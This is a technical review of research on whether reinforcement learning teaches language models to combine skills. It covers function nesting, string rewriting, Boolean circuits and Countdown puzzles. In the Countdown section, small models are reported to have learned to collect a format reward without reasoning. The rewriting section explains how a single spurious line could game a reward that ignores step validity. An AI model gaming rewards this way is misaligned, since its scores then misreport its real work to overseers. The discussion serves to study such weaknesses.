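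Training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on single operations barely helped with chains of operations, while training on chains improved accuracy on them substantially and preserved or improved accuracy on single operations. OLMo and Llama models showed the same asymmetry on chains that mix insertions with deletions. The asymmetry was largest on a task that builds a tree by splitting a list, processing the halves separately and merging the results. On this task, the accuracy of a model trained on the separate operations fell to near zero as the lists grew.

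Part of the explanation is that small error rates compound over a chain of operations. He and colleagues prove a bound on this effect that also covers situations a model may rarely meet when practicing single operations, such as deleting from the result of an earlier insertion. Conversely, if a wrong first operation always ruins the chain, the error rate on first operations cannot exceed the error rate on whole chains. A model that rarely fails on chains therefore also rarely fails on single operations of the kind that begin them.

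The proof explains why a model can do well on single operations and badly on chains, but not why further training on single operations helps so little, since fewer errors per operation should mean fewer failed chains. On the tree task, the model was already near its ceiling on the separate operations. GRPO learns nothing from groups where every answer is correct, so most of that practice probably had no effect. The runs also lasted only 30 steps, too few to rule out a delayed improvement, since the plateau on Manufactoria lasted 450 steps.

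These results are consistent with those of Yuan and colleagues, whose model also failed to combine functions when it had practised only single ones. They argue that the training in *OMEGA* likewise gave the model no incentive to combine skills.

### When practising combinations fails

The result in *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) is harder to reconcile. Its model did practise combined problems. These used arithmetic modulo 11, where only the remainder after division by 11 counts, and each problem gave the eleven numbers new symbols. The model had to find either the result of a series of steps or, given the result, the starting number. For example, if adding 3 and then 1 to an unknown number gives 3, the model can undo the steps by computing 3 − 1 = 2 and then 2 − 3 = −1, which is 10 modulo 11.

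Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct first learned from worked solutions that used a forward method (apply the steps in order), a backward method (undo them from the end), or a mixture of the two. Either method can in principle solve both kinds of problem, but each is awkward for one kind. Supervised training used problems of two to five steps, and reinforcement learning then used problems of six to nine. The table shows the percentage of six-to-nine-step problems the model solved before and after reinforcement learning.

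| Worked solutions | Find the result, before | After | Find the starting number, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 97.1 | 99.3 | 10.7 | 11.0 |
| Backward only | 11.9 | 11.6 | 38.9 | 96.0 |
| Both | 64.3 | 97.1 | 27.1 | 94.1 |

A model that had seen both methods learned to choose the right one for each problem. A model that had seen only one method improved at using it but never found the other, and its score on the awkward kind of problem stayed close to the 9% expected from random guessing.

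The composition experiment has the same structure, but its problems chain several small ones together, with each answer feeding into the next. When the worked solutions included some two-part chains, reinforcement learning greatly improved accuracy on chains of three to five parts. Without them, reinforcement learning on the longer chains brought no improvement, even though the model could solve the individual parts. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can extend composition but not teach it from scratch, and they acknowledge the tension with Yuan and colleagues.

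### Differences that could explain the disagreement

The two experiments differ in the difficulty of the first combined problems. Yuan and colleagues began with combinations of two functions, the minimum. If their starting model solved these about 15% of the time, 93% of its groups of 16 answers would have included a correct one. Krishnamurthy and colleagues went straight from separate problems to chains of three to five parts, where sound solutions were probably much rarer.

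Their answers are also easy to guess, because only eleven are possible. A model that guesses will produce at least one correct answer in 53% of groups of eight, the group size used. GRPO then reinforces whatever reasoning came before the lucky guess. A string such as hHtTkK is almost impossible to guess, so a correct answer is much better evidence that the model followed the right steps. If this is the main cause, longer answers or a reward for each part might let the model learn composition without any examples.

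The models' training before reinforcement learning also differed. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on more than 100,000 of its own varied answers. Krishnamurthy and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 2,048 solutions written to fixed templates. A model that has learned to follow a template exactly may rarely try anything else, which would leave few other approaches for reinforcement learning to reward.

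"Single skill" also means different things in different experiments. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses invented biographies to study questions that combine facts a model has memorized with facts given in the prompt. One example asks for the occupation of the business partner of a magazine's new chief editor. In supervised training, one model learned to answer from memory and from the prompt separately, while another learned the combined questions directly.

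The model trained directly on combined questions solved 90.3% of new questions that followed familiar patterns, but only 18.4% of those involving a type of relationship, such as "adviser", that had not appeared in its training questions. Reinforcement learning barely improved this model, but greatly improved the one that had learned the two skills separately, including on unfamiliar relationships. This seems to strongly support Yuan and colleagues, but it is also consistent with Krishnamurthy and colleagues' view that reinforcement learning extends composition already present in earlier training. The questions used to teach each skill already required two to five linked facts, so the model had learned to chain facts before reinforcement learning began and only had to mix the two sources.

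In nested functions, chains of operations and linked arithmetic problems, the output of one step is the input to the next. Sun and colleagues deliberately excluded such problems from the composition tests in *OMEGA*. To find a common divisor of two polynomials, for example, a model has to see that an idea learned on whole numbers also applies to polynomials, rather than run one practised method after the other. The success of Yuan and colleagues on nested strings is no evidence that practice on combined problems would teach a model to make that connection.

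| Experiment | Reinforcement learning on | Combined problems afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Single functions | Near zero from three functions on |
| Yuan and colleagues | Two-function problems | Improved, including at greater depth |
| Sun and colleagues, *OMEGA* | Separate skills | Little or no gain in most pairs |
| He and colleagues | Single operations | Little gain |
| He and colleagues | Chains of operations | Large gain |
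| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Longer chains, after examples of short ones | Large gain |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Longer chains, with no earlier examples | No gain |
| Cheng and colleagues | Combined questions, after both separate skills | Large gain |

Models clearly improved only after practicing on combined problems, and even that practice was not always enough. No study seems to have separately varied the difficulty of the first combined problems, how easily answers can be guessed, and the style of the earlier examples, so the explanation for the failure in *Select and Improve* remains a conjecture.

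### Whether a learned composition is a new skill

Yuan and colleagues argue that combining known skills counts as learning a new one. They cite research on human learning, especially John Anderson's 1982 account, in which people acquire cognitive skills by combining simpler ones and then making the combination automatic. On this view, if combinations didn't count as new skills, people could be said to learn very little after childhood. The paper's evidence is also stronger than higher scores on practised problems, because the improvement carried over to functions the model had never combined, to deeper nesting and, to some extent, to Countdown.

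The opposing answer is that the model already had everything it needed. Krishnamurthy and colleagues treat composition as an improvement of an existing way of reasoning, and they found no new ways of reasoning in their experiments. Yuan and colleagues define a new skill as a strategy that solves previously unsolvable problems by systematically combining existing abilities. By that definition, success on nested functions almost automatically counts as a new skill. If a new skill must instead be a method the model could not have put together from what it knew, the same result is better use of old skills.

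Llama may also have had the skill before the experiment. Nested calls are common in Python code, so pretraining must have included many examples of evaluating them from the inside out. The first stage of training then presented about 116,000 answers that each applied a single function and stopped. A model that ignores the nesting afterwards may be repeating what this stage taught it, much as a prompt template made a capable model score zero on school mathematics. If so, reinforcement learning on two-function problems partly restored an ability that fine-tuning had suppressed.

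An experimenter could easily check this before the first stage by showing Llama the code for two or three functions and asking for the result of a nested call, a test Yuan and colleagues do not report. If the model usually worked through the functions in the right order, the later gains would be better described as recovering composition and applying it to memorized functions. If it usually ignored the nesting, the case for a new skill would be much stronger.

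## Symbol rewriting with a known training history

Yuan and colleagues could not rule out that Llama already knew how to evaluate nested functions. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided this problem in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* by training a small model from scratch on program-generated text. They know every kind of step in its pretraining data, and a program can check every step the model wrote after reinforcement learning.

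### Expanding and contracting strings

The model works with strings written in a 20-letter alphabet. Each letter has between one and three replacement strings, two to six letters long, and no replacement string belongs to more than one letter. In the published example, *a* can become *qs*, *q* can become *nd* or *imr*, and *s* can become *iq*, *bb* or *fflgj*. Replacing a letter with one of its strings is an expansion, and the reverse is a contraction.

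To make the pretraining text, a generator started from a random string and applied 5 to 50 random moves, each an expansion or a contraction by a single rule. It wrote each move on its own line, with the string before and after. The model, a 12-layer transformer, therefore saw many legal moves but no attempt to reach a goal and no line that applied two rules at once.

Reinforcement learning added a goal. A program picks a letter, expands it several times and gives the model the resulting string, which the model has to contract back to the original letter. The string *ndiq* comes from *a*, and a step-by-step solution takes three lines:

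| Line | String before | Contraction | String after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *ndiq* | *nd* becomes *q* | *qiq* |
| 2 | *qiq* | *iq* becomes *s* | *qs* |
| 3 | *qs* | *qs* becomes *a* | *a* |

On each line the model writes both strings and, between them, the rule it used and the positions of the letters it contracted.

A model that skips the intermediate strings can go from *ndiq* to *a* in one line. Abdulsalam and colleagues call this a macro step, a single rewrite that replaces several sequential contractions. A parallel step performs independent contractions at once, such as contracting *nd* and *iq* to turn *ndiq* into *qs*. Each line contains the string twice, so skipping a line saves many tokens, especially early on, when the strings are longest.

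### Problems that do not fit in 256 tokens

The model may write at most 256 tokens per answer, and difficulty depends on how far the shortest step-by-step solution exceeds that limit. Abdulsalam and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary limit of three steps. The string *bbimrgdg* takes four contractions to reach *b*, one too many:

bbimrgdg → bbqgdg → bbqjg → sqjg → b

A parallel step that contracts *imr* and *gd* together goes straight from the first string to the third, and the solution fits.

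In the real experiment, step-by-step solutions fit within the limit for 60% of the training problems. Another 20% needed one contraction more than would fit, and the last 20% needed two more. The problems whose solutions fit gave GRPO correct answers to learn from at the start. The test used 80 new problems whose step-by-step solutions did not fit, divided into five levels that seem to correspond to one to five contractions more than would fit. The table shows the percentage that the starting model solved.

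| Attempts per problem | All levels | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 11.25 | 50.0 | 6.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 256 | 13.75 | 50.0 | 12.5 | 6.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,024 | 17.5 | 62.5 | 18.75 | 6.25 | 0 | 0 |

On levels 4 and 5, the starting model failed all 32,768 attempts, so its average success rate there was below about 0.01%. After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems on both levels within 16 attempts. Its training problems were at most two contractions over the limit, so it had also extrapolated to harder problems than it was trained on.

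These zeros partly reflect the output limit. A starting model that made every contraction perfectly, one per line, would still score zero on all five levels because it would run out of tokens. The model learned to compress a solution, but the scores do not show that it was unable to reduce the strings before training. Running the starting model with a longer limit would test whether it could. It should be able to write longer solutions, since its pretraining sequences were 512 tokens long.

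The starting model could already take shortcuts. No step-by-step solution fits on any of these levels, so each of the ten level 1 problems it solved must have included a line that did more than one contraction, legitimately or not. Reinforcement learning therefore had some shortcuts to build on at the easier levels.

### Checking each step

An answer earns a reward of 1 if its lines have the right format, each line starts with the string that ended the previous one, and the last string is the correct letter, whether or not the steps are legal. A model could therefore write one line that turns the whole string into a single letter. A random letter would be right one time in twenty, which is enough to pass 56% of problems at pass@16. If the prompt also names the target letter, which the paper is inconsistent about, this trick would always work. A high pass@16 would therefore be weak evidence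 that a model can apply the rules unless the steps were also checked.

Abdulsalam and colleagues classified each step by checking the strings before and after it against the known rules. A step that applies one rule is primitive. Any other step is macro or parallel if some combination of contractions has the same effect, and spurious if none does. Going from *qiq* to *a* is a valid macro step, because *iq* contracts to *s* and *qs* to *a*. No series of contractions turns *qiq* into *t*, so that step would be spurious. Under GRPO, the number of spurious steps stayed low throughout training. Rejection fine-tuning (RFT) on the same prompts produced many more.

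At first, successful answers consisted mostly of primitive contractions, which became more reliable with training. Of the shortcuts, macro steps began to increase around iteration 5,000 and outnumbered primitive steps by about iteration 12,500. Parallel steps came later and increased steadily. New macro rules appeared throughout the run, most quickly around iteration 10,000, but by the end most macro steps reused a rule from an earlier checkpoint.

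Abdulsalam and colleagues compare this to the way people group several operations into one as they gain expertise. The reuse could also mean that the model learned individual macro steps, with no general ability to combine rules. The published example has 38 rules, which combine into about 200 macro steps of two contractions each, few enough for a model to learn one at a time. The test problems use the same rules as the training problems, so the test results do not distinguish between the two explanations.

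### How GRPO filters out bad shortcuts

GRPO's advantages explain how training could favour valid shortcuts when the reward ignores validity. Take any feature that an answer either has or lacks, such as a particular macro step. In a group of G answers with n successes, let k⁺ be the number of successes that contain the feature and k⁻ the number of failures that do. Each success has an advantage of √((G−n)/n) and each failure −√(n/(G−n)), as the opening section showed. Adding these over all the answers with the feature gives the total push on it:

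push = √(n(G−n)) × (k⁺/n − k⁻/(G−n))

The square root is positive, so the sign depends on the bracket, which is the feature's frequency among successes minus its frequency among failures.

In a group of 16 with 4 successes and 12 failures, each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The square root of 4 × 12 is about 6.93.

| Step | In successes | In failures | Difference in frequency | Push |
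|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful macro step | 3 of 4 | 2 of 12 | 0.75 − 0.17 = +0.58 | +4.04 |
| Spurious step | 2 of 4 | 8 of 12 | 0.50 − 0.67 = −0.17 | −1.15 |

GRPO makes the spurious step less likely even though half of the correct answers contain it, because a spurious step usually leads to the wrong letter and so tends to be more common among failures. On problems that exceed the token limit, every success contains a shortcut, so training can only make shortcuts more likely overall, but comparing how often each one appears in successes and failures separates valid shortcuts from spurious ones. The formula leaves out clipping and the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and it treats a step as one unit, whereas training adjusts individual tokens.

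RFT discards the failures. In the example it trains on four answers, two of which contain the spurious step. Training on these answers should make the step slightly rarer, because the model currently writes it in 10 of its 16 answers. Abdulsalam and colleagues argue that RFT copies the bad step along with the good one because it discards the failures, but they also prove that, with unlimited samples and very small updates, RFT pushes the model in the same direction as reinforcement learning with a binary reward.

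The methods differ more when samples are few. The experiments used groups of four answers, so a hard problem would often yield a single success. RFT then trains on that whole answer, including any spurious step. If the three failures contain the same spurious step, GRPO gives that step a weight of +1.73 from the success and −0.58 from each failure, and these cancel. This fits the learning curves, in which RFT improved faster at first, mostly on the easier levels, and then levelled off while GRPO kept improving.

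An independent comparison supports GRPO's advantage over RFT but not the idea that GRPO brings discovery. In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on a generated counting task, in which the model filters and transforms a range of whole numbers and reports a result such as the sum or median. GRPO beat RFT by 8.4 to 10.9 percentage points on new problems, although Chaudhry tuned only RFT's settings. GRPO learns nothing from prompts on which all answers agree, so Chaudhry also tried training RFT only on the 73 prompts where the starting model had mixed results, but this did not help. Having RFT sample fresh answers from the improving model over three rounds closed 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap. The rest could come from GRPO learning from failures or from it drawing new answers at each of its 300 steps.

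The starting model in that study already solved 98% of the first hundred test problems within 64 attempts, and the GRPO models solved about 96%. GRPO made the model more reliable but did not expand the range of problems it could solve. The GRPO models also wrote longer answers than the starting model. On problems larger than any in training, one set of them hit the 4,352-token limit 47.5% of the time, compared with 13% for the starting model. A token limit alone therefore does not teach a model to compress its answers. In the rewriting task, by contrast, the hardest training problems could be solved only by a shorter route.

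### What pretraining had to contain

Because Abdulsalam and colleagues generated the pretraining text, they could change it and train again. They varied the contraction weight ρ. Raising it makes a contraction more likely whenever one is possible. If a string allows three expansions and one contraction, the generator contracts with probability 1/4 when ρ is 1 and 4/7 when ρ is 4, the value in the main experiment. A higher weight produces more contractions overall, and also longer runs of them, since a string that has just been contracted may allow another contraction.

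The model never reliably learned macro or parallel steps during reinforcement learning when the weight was low, but it learned them earlier and used them more as the weight increased. To test whether the arrangement of contractions mattered apart from their number, Abdulsalam and colleagues made a control text with as many contractions as the ρ = 2 text but fewer in succession. The model trained on it behaved much like the one trained with ρ = 1. They conclude that reinforcement learning can compress only if pretraining organises contractions into sustained reductions.

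There are two other ways to read this. A model that rarely strings contractions together will rarely finish even a short reduction, so it will earn fewer rewards and take longer to reach any later stage. By the waiting-time formula, the delay could be very long, and in a run of fixed length it would look the same as a permanent failure. Consecutive contractions may also teach the shortcut. When *qiq* contracts to *qs* and then to *a*, the text places *a* only a few tokens after *qiq*, so a model that skips a line is writing something it has often seen nearby. Checking whether the low-weight models solved the easy problems as often as the others would test the first explanation.

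Experiments on language models support the broader point that practice on single steps is not enough. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) distinguishes how well a model performs each step from how often it produces a whole solution. On synthetic tasks with three small language models, some checkpoints performed every step reliably but did not improve under reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution during training. A modest amount of supervised training on combined steps was enough to make reinforcement learning work. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* likewise found that models generalised better after training on traces that combine several operations than after training on the operations separately.

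The compressed steps in the rewriting experiment are new in that none appeared in the pretraining text. But the ablation shows that the model learned them only if it had already been trained on the sequences they compress. The result therefore falls between sharpening and discovering a method from scratch.

### Boolean circuits and an ordinary language model

Abdulsalam and colleagues also tested whether compression appears in Qwen3-4B, which was pretrained on ordinary text. The task is to simplify a Boolean circuit, a list of logic gates that each combine two values of 0 or 1. For example, a circuit's first gate might be B ⊕ B and its second A ⊕ (the first gate). The ⊕ gate, exclusive or, outputs 1 only when its inputs differ, so the first gate always outputs 0 and the second always outputs A. A step-by-step solution removes one gate per line, while a macro step goes directly from A ⊕ (B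 ⊕ B) to A.

The gates had meaningless names, so the model could not rely on what it knew about the word XOR. Supervised training taught it what each gate does, the format and how to remove single gates, but included no macro steps. GRPO training then used a binary reward on the final answer and a 128-token limit. Variable names changed with every problem, so the model could not succeed by memorizing particular strings, as it might have with the 20 letters.

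The table lists four patterns in the trained model's solutions to new circuits. X and Y stand for any expression, ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and ¬ means "not". The third column shows how often the model correctly applied each pattern in circuits where it could.

| Pattern | Needed during GRPO training | Correctly applied |
|---|---|---|
| X ⊕ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X ∧ (Y ⊕ ¬Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
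| X ∨ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X ∧ Y) ∨ X → X | No | 0 of 11 |

Each correct use involved a different set of variables, so the model had learned patterns that apply to new names. The model also used the third pattern, which no training problem had required. A program checked every step with exact Boolean algebra and found no invalid steps in the successful answers at any level of difficulty. This check is stricter than the reward in the rewriting task, and it rules out success by lucky guessing.

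The transfer extended to the third pattern but not the fourth. In the first three, part of the expression always equals 0 or 1, so the model can compute that part, substitute it and simplify again. A macro step only skips the intermediate line. The fourth pattern, absorption, has no such part. X ∧ Y cannot be simplified on its own, so removing one gate at a time never leads to X, and compressing known steps cannot produce the rule. Absorption is a standard textbook rule, and Qwen3-4B's pretraining data probably included many statements of it, yet the model never used it here. This is some evidence that the other patterns came from later training rather than recall, though only nine circuits support the third.

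Reinforcement learning helped less in a related experiment. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, Ma and Anand (2026) trained Qwen3 models of three sizes and a Llama model to write programs from 119 basic operations, a task on which the starting models scored zero. Supervised training taught the models to combine operations if its examples were irreducible, meaning that no shorter program would do the same job. A handful of these was enough, while ten times as many examples with shortcuts had no effect. Reinforcement learning preserved the depth of composition the models had reached but did not increase it.

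The two findings are compatible if compression and depth are different skills. In the rewriting and circuit tasks, the model learned to write familiar sequences in fewer lines. Ma and Anand asked for longer combinations than the supervised examples had taught, which requires getting more steps right. Yuan and colleagues did see gains at greater depth, so depth alone cannot explain the difference. The choice of supervised examples may matter as much as the reinforcement learning that follows.

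## Countdown: larger puzzles and the shape of solutions

A model that solves longer problems after training may have learned new ways to combine operations, or it may be repeating a familiar procedure more times. The string and rewriting experiments could not easily distinguish these explanations, because their harder problems were mostly just longer. In Countdown, the player combines given numbers using basic arithmetic to reach a target. It is better suited to distinguishing the two explanations, because puzzles with equally many numbers can need solutions with quite different structures.

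### A familiar game with endless instances

Countdown began as a television game, in France in 1972 and in Britain in 1982. Contestants get six numbers and a target, and need not use every number. Most experiments with language models use a smaller version with three or four numbers, in which a solution must use each number exactly once. A program can generate an endless supply of these puzzles and check an answer by evaluating the expression.

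In a newly generated Countdown puzzle, only the numbers are new to a pretrained model. *The (Final) Countdown* (Alliot, 2015) presents a basic search program that takes about a hundredth of a second per six-number puzzle. It also describes solving methods published since 1980 and mentions the many websites that discuss how to program the game. A model that learns Countdown has therefore probably not invented a method, but researchers can still measure how reliably it searches and which solutions it misses.

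The standard method is depth-first search. A program combines two numbers, puts the result back among the rest, and repeats this until one number remains. If that number is not the target, the program returns to its last choice and tries another. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives an example with the numbers 2, 3 and 5 and the target 10. The search begins with 2 × 5 = 10, but the 3 is still unused, and neither 10 + 3 nor 10 − 3 gives 10. It then tries 2 × 3 = 6, but 6 + 5 = 11 and 6 − 5 = 1. Next it tries 2 + 3 = 5, and 5 + 5 = 10 reaches the target.

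By Alliot's formula, this search takes at most n! × (n−1)! × 2^(n−1) operations for n numbers, which is 48 for three numbers, 1,152 for four, 46,080 for five and about 2.8 million for six. Each extra number adds one operation to the solution but multiplies this maximum by 24, then 40, then 60.

### Solutions as trees

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, classify solutions by drawing each expression as a tree, with the last operation at the top and the given numbers at the ends of the branches.

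```
 (3 + 5) × (9 − 2) = 56        8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) = 24

          ×                          ÷
        /   \                      /   \
       +     −                    8     −
      / \   / \                        / \
     3   5 9   2                      3   ÷

/ \

8   3
```

The tree on the left is balanced, with two numbers on each side of the multiplication. A model can factor 56 as 8 × 7 and make 8 from 3 and 5, which leaves the easy two-number puzzle of making 7 from 9 and 2.

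The tree on the right is right-heavy, with one number to the left of the root division and three to the right. Here 8 ÷ 3 is 2⅔, 3 − 2⅔ is ⅓, and 8 ÷ ⅓ is 24. A model that writes this expression from left to right has to write "8 ÷" before it has worked out the divisor.

Park and colleagues replace the numbers with letters to get a pattern, such as A ÷ (B − C ÷ D), and treat equivalent expressions such as (A + B) + C and C + (A + B) as one pattern. There are 18 patterns for three numbers, 96 for four, 558 for five and 3,494 for six.

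The usual training data cover these patterns badly. Park and colleagues sampled 10,000 puzzles from TinyZero, a widely used Countdown training project, and found that 18 of the 114 patterns for three and four numbers solved none of them. Common generators build random expressions and keep those whose value is a whole number from 1 to 99, which favours addition and subtraction. Two other generators reject fractions in the intermediate steps, so they cannot produce 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3). Park and colleagues instead chose a pattern first, then looked for numbers that fit it. This produced 418,619 training puzzles, spread almost evenly over the patterns.

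### From four numbers to six

The Qwen2.5 models were trained with GRPO only on puzzles of three and four numbers. The reward was 0.1 for the right format and another 0.9 for a correct answer. The table gives percentages before and after training. The results for the 7-billion-parameter model come from the checkpoint just before the training reward began to fall.

| Numbers | 1.5B model, one attempt | 1.5B model, pass@32 | 7B model, one attempt | 7B model, pass@32 |
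|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (trained) | 2 → 100 | 42 → 100 | 10 → 100 | 88 → 100 |
| 4 (trained) | 0 → 82 | 0 → 93 | 2 → 86 | 36 → 98 |
| 5 (new) | 0 → 36 | 2 → 68 | 0 → 46 | 8 → 75 |
| 6 (new) | 0 → 10 | 1 → 41 | 0 → 17 | 2 → 45 |

These averages exclude unstable runs, including one of the three runs with the smallest model. Small models often learned to get the 0.1 format reward without reasoning. Some later began to reason again and improved, while others never did. Starting with groups of 16 answers instead of 4 made recovery more likely. In a separate test with three runs per condition, the 1.5-billion-parameter model recovered in every run when trained only on four-number puzzles, and in none when trained only on three-number puzzles.

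The smaller model's failures on five-number puzzles must be concentrated in some of the puzzles. If every puzzle had the same 36% chance of being solved on each attempt, the model would have solved nearly all of them within 32 attempts, but it solved 68%.

### What success on larger puzzles can show

Giving a model larger puzzles than it saw in training tests whether it has learned an algorithm. A general procedure should still work with five numbers, whereas memorized solutions or tricks that work only with three or four should fail.

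A model that has learned a correct procedure can still score poorly on larger puzzles, because errors compound over more steps. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes 50 steps without a mistake about 60% of the time and 200 steps about 13% of the time.

Arithmetic errors do less harm in Countdown than this calculation suggests, because an error in a failed attempt often doesn't change the outcome. *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (Lee, Sun and colleagues, 2025) shows a trained model evaluating 40 − 14 − 20 as −10 instead of 6. Neither value equals the target of 28, so the model still correctly rejects the attempt, and it goes on to find 40 × 14 ÷ 20. An error matters if it makes the model reject a correct expression or accept a wrong one. The growth of the search is probably a bigger obstacle than arithmetic.

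Success on larger puzzles is ambiguous too, because generic trial and error also carries over to them. A model can write an expression, compare its value with the target and try another if they differ, with any number of inputs. Its score then depends on how many attempts it makes and how many solutions each puzzle has. Park and colleagues allowed 1,024 tokens for puzzles with three or four numbers, 2,048 for five and 4,096 for six, which also left room for more attempts on the larger puzzles.

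They argue that the starting models were close to guessing at random. Assuming ten guesses per answer, they estimate that a random guesser would solve about 10% of the three-number puzzles and 5% of the four-number ones. But four numbers can form up to 2,304 expressions, and ten guesses cover only 0.4% of those, so the 5% estimate holds only if a typical puzzle has around a dozen solutions. Six numbers can form up to 2.5 million expressions, and probably have many more solutions per puzzle.

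An experimenter could settle whether a model chooses its attempts well or only makes more of them by listing every solution to each test puzzle, which a program can do quickly, and calculating how often random guessing would succeed with as many attempts as the model wrote. A model that does much better than random guessing must be choosing its attempts well. Comparing the starting and trained models at the same answer length would show how much of the gain from training comes from trying more expressions.

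Accuracy per step is another useful control, and a program can measure it by checking the arithmetic and the verdict on every line. If the trained model is equally accurate per line on four and six numbers, its lower score on six comes from the search. A calculator can remove arithmetic errors. In *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), the model sends an expression to a calculator and reads the result before it answers, so most of the remaining failures should come from poor search.

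Models trained by imitation are also less accurate on puzzles with more numbers, so the drop that Park and colleagues measured is not specific to reinforcement learning. The best model in *Breaking Diffusion* (2026) solved 87.6% of puzzles with four numbers and 44.4% with five.

### Patterns left out of training

Park and colleagues also tested new solution structures on puzzle sizes the model had practised. They removed the pattern A ÷ B + C from the training set, along with 14 four-number patterns that contain it or reduce to it after one operation. They then sampled 1,024 answers to each test puzzle from the 1.5-billion-parameter model before and after training. For some of the removed patterns, the table shows how many of about 10,000 answers used the pattern correctly on the ten puzzles built from it.

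| Missing pattern | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| A ÷ B + C | 127 | 5,631 |
| A ÷ B + C ÷ D | 24 | 7,159 |
| A × B + C ÷ D | 32 | 6,570 |
| A ÷ (B + C) + D | 0 | 619 |
| A ÷ (B ÷ C + D) | 0 | 438 |
| (A ÷ B + C) ÷ D | 0 | 21 |

The starting model wrote every missing pattern somewhere in its answers, but rarely on a puzzle that the pattern could solve. Park and colleagues conclude that the model lacked the skill of deciding when to use each one. The gains range from 70% of answers for A ÷ B + C ÷ D to 0.2% for (A ÷ B + C) ÷ D. These figures may understate the model's success, because a puzzle built from one pattern often has other solutions.

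Those other solutions also weaken the claim that the model received no training on the missing patterns. Suppose a training puzzle gives the numbers 3, 4 and 6 and the target 6. Its generator may have built it from (6 − 4) × 3, but 6 ÷ 3 + 4, which uses a missing pattern, also equals 6, and a model that found it would earn the full reward. A stricter test would remove every training puzzle that a missing pattern can solve.

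In a broader version of the test, the model trained on a random half of the patterns. The final 1.5-billion-parameter model still used about 96% of all the four-number patterns and solved 68% of the four-number puzzles in one attempt. Training on every pattern gave better results on five-number puzzles, with a pass@32 of 68% compared with 52% after training on half.

### Why right-heavy solutions are harder

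During training, a pattern usually appeared in the model's answers well before the model used it reliably. Park and colleagues call a pattern reliable once at least 80% of the final answers that use it are correct. Among four-number patterns, balanced ones became reliable first, then left-heavy, then right-heavy. The same order held for five-number puzzles, which the model was never trained on.

They attribute the weakness on right-heavy trees to a "lookahead bottleneck", the need to choose an operation before working out the complicated part that follows it. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers, averaged over the four-number patterns of each shape.

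| Last operation | Numbers on each side | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | 3 and 1 (left-heavy) | 81 | 78 | 84 |
| Subtraction | 2 and 2 (balanced) | 92 | 89 | 90 |
| Subtraction | 1 and 3 (right-heavy) | 73 | 76 | 86 |
| Division | 3 and 1 (left-heavy) | 77 | 77 | 83 |
| Division | 2 and 2 (balanced) | 88 | 85 | 91 |
| Division | 1 and 3 (right-heavy) | 61 | 76 | 80 |

Balanced trees did best in every comparison, which may be because they are shallower, with two levels of operations instead of three. The weakness on right-heavy trees is large only in the smallest model. It is one or two points in the 3-billion-parameter model, and the largest model did slightly better on right-heavy subtractions than on left-heavy ones. Results for a single shape also varied between runs, with standard deviations of up to 17 points. The evidence fits a difficulty that lasts through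 training in a small model better than the "fundamental" barrier that Park and colleagues describe.

To test the lookahead explanation, they had the 3-billion-parameter model write expressions as nested functions, so that 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) became div(8, sub(3, div(8, 3))). In this notation every operation comes before both of its inputs, so left-heavy trees require as much planning as right-heavy ones. The gap between the two mostly disappeared from the learning curves, as the explanation predicts. But this model's final scores had shown almost no gap in ordinary notation, so the test is weaker than it would have been with the smallest model.

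The order was different in a supervised control, where the smallest model trained on correct solutions with no written reasoning. It learned right-heavy four-number patterns first and balanced ones last. Park and colleagues conclude that the usual order comes from reinforcement learning and not from the puzzles themselves. But they had only one supervised run, and they had to lower the reliability threshold to 50% because the model learned so few patterns well.

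The bottleneck may also depend on how a model writes its search. A model that tries whole expressions has to plan ahead, but one that works in steps can build the same solution from the inside out. It can compute 8 ÷ 3, subtract the result from 3, and divide 8 by what is left. It then has no planning to do when it writes the final expression.

### Habits that the starting model already had

Trial and error requires a model to check its attempts and try again. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, found that this behavior largely determined which models learned Countdown. Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B started with similarly low scores, but after 250 steps of reinforcement learning with PPO, Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

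A language model then classified the two models' answers for four behaviours: checking results, backtracking from a failed approach, setting intermediate goals, and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all four far more often than Llama before any reinforcement learning, and it checked and backtracked more as it improved during training.

To test whether the behaviours caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama on Countdown answers that displayed them. After reinforcement learning, this Llama matched Qwen. Examples with the behaviours but wrong final answers worked just as well as correct ones. Examples with no reasoning, or with meaningless filler of the same length, left Llama at 30–35%, so longer answers alone were not enough. But the wrong examples still gave Llama practice in writing and evaluating Countdown expressions, which the filler did not, so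 this comparison cannot fully separate the effect of the behaviours from that of practice at the game.

A further experiment avoids that problem. Gandhi and colleagues continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of ordinary mathematical text, selected for containing the four behaviours and rewritten as questions with worked answers. This Llama also matched Qwen after reinforcement learning on Countdown, while a version trained on similar text without the behaviours improved little. Apparently, the model needed to have the behaviours already, and reinforcement learning then made them more frequent.

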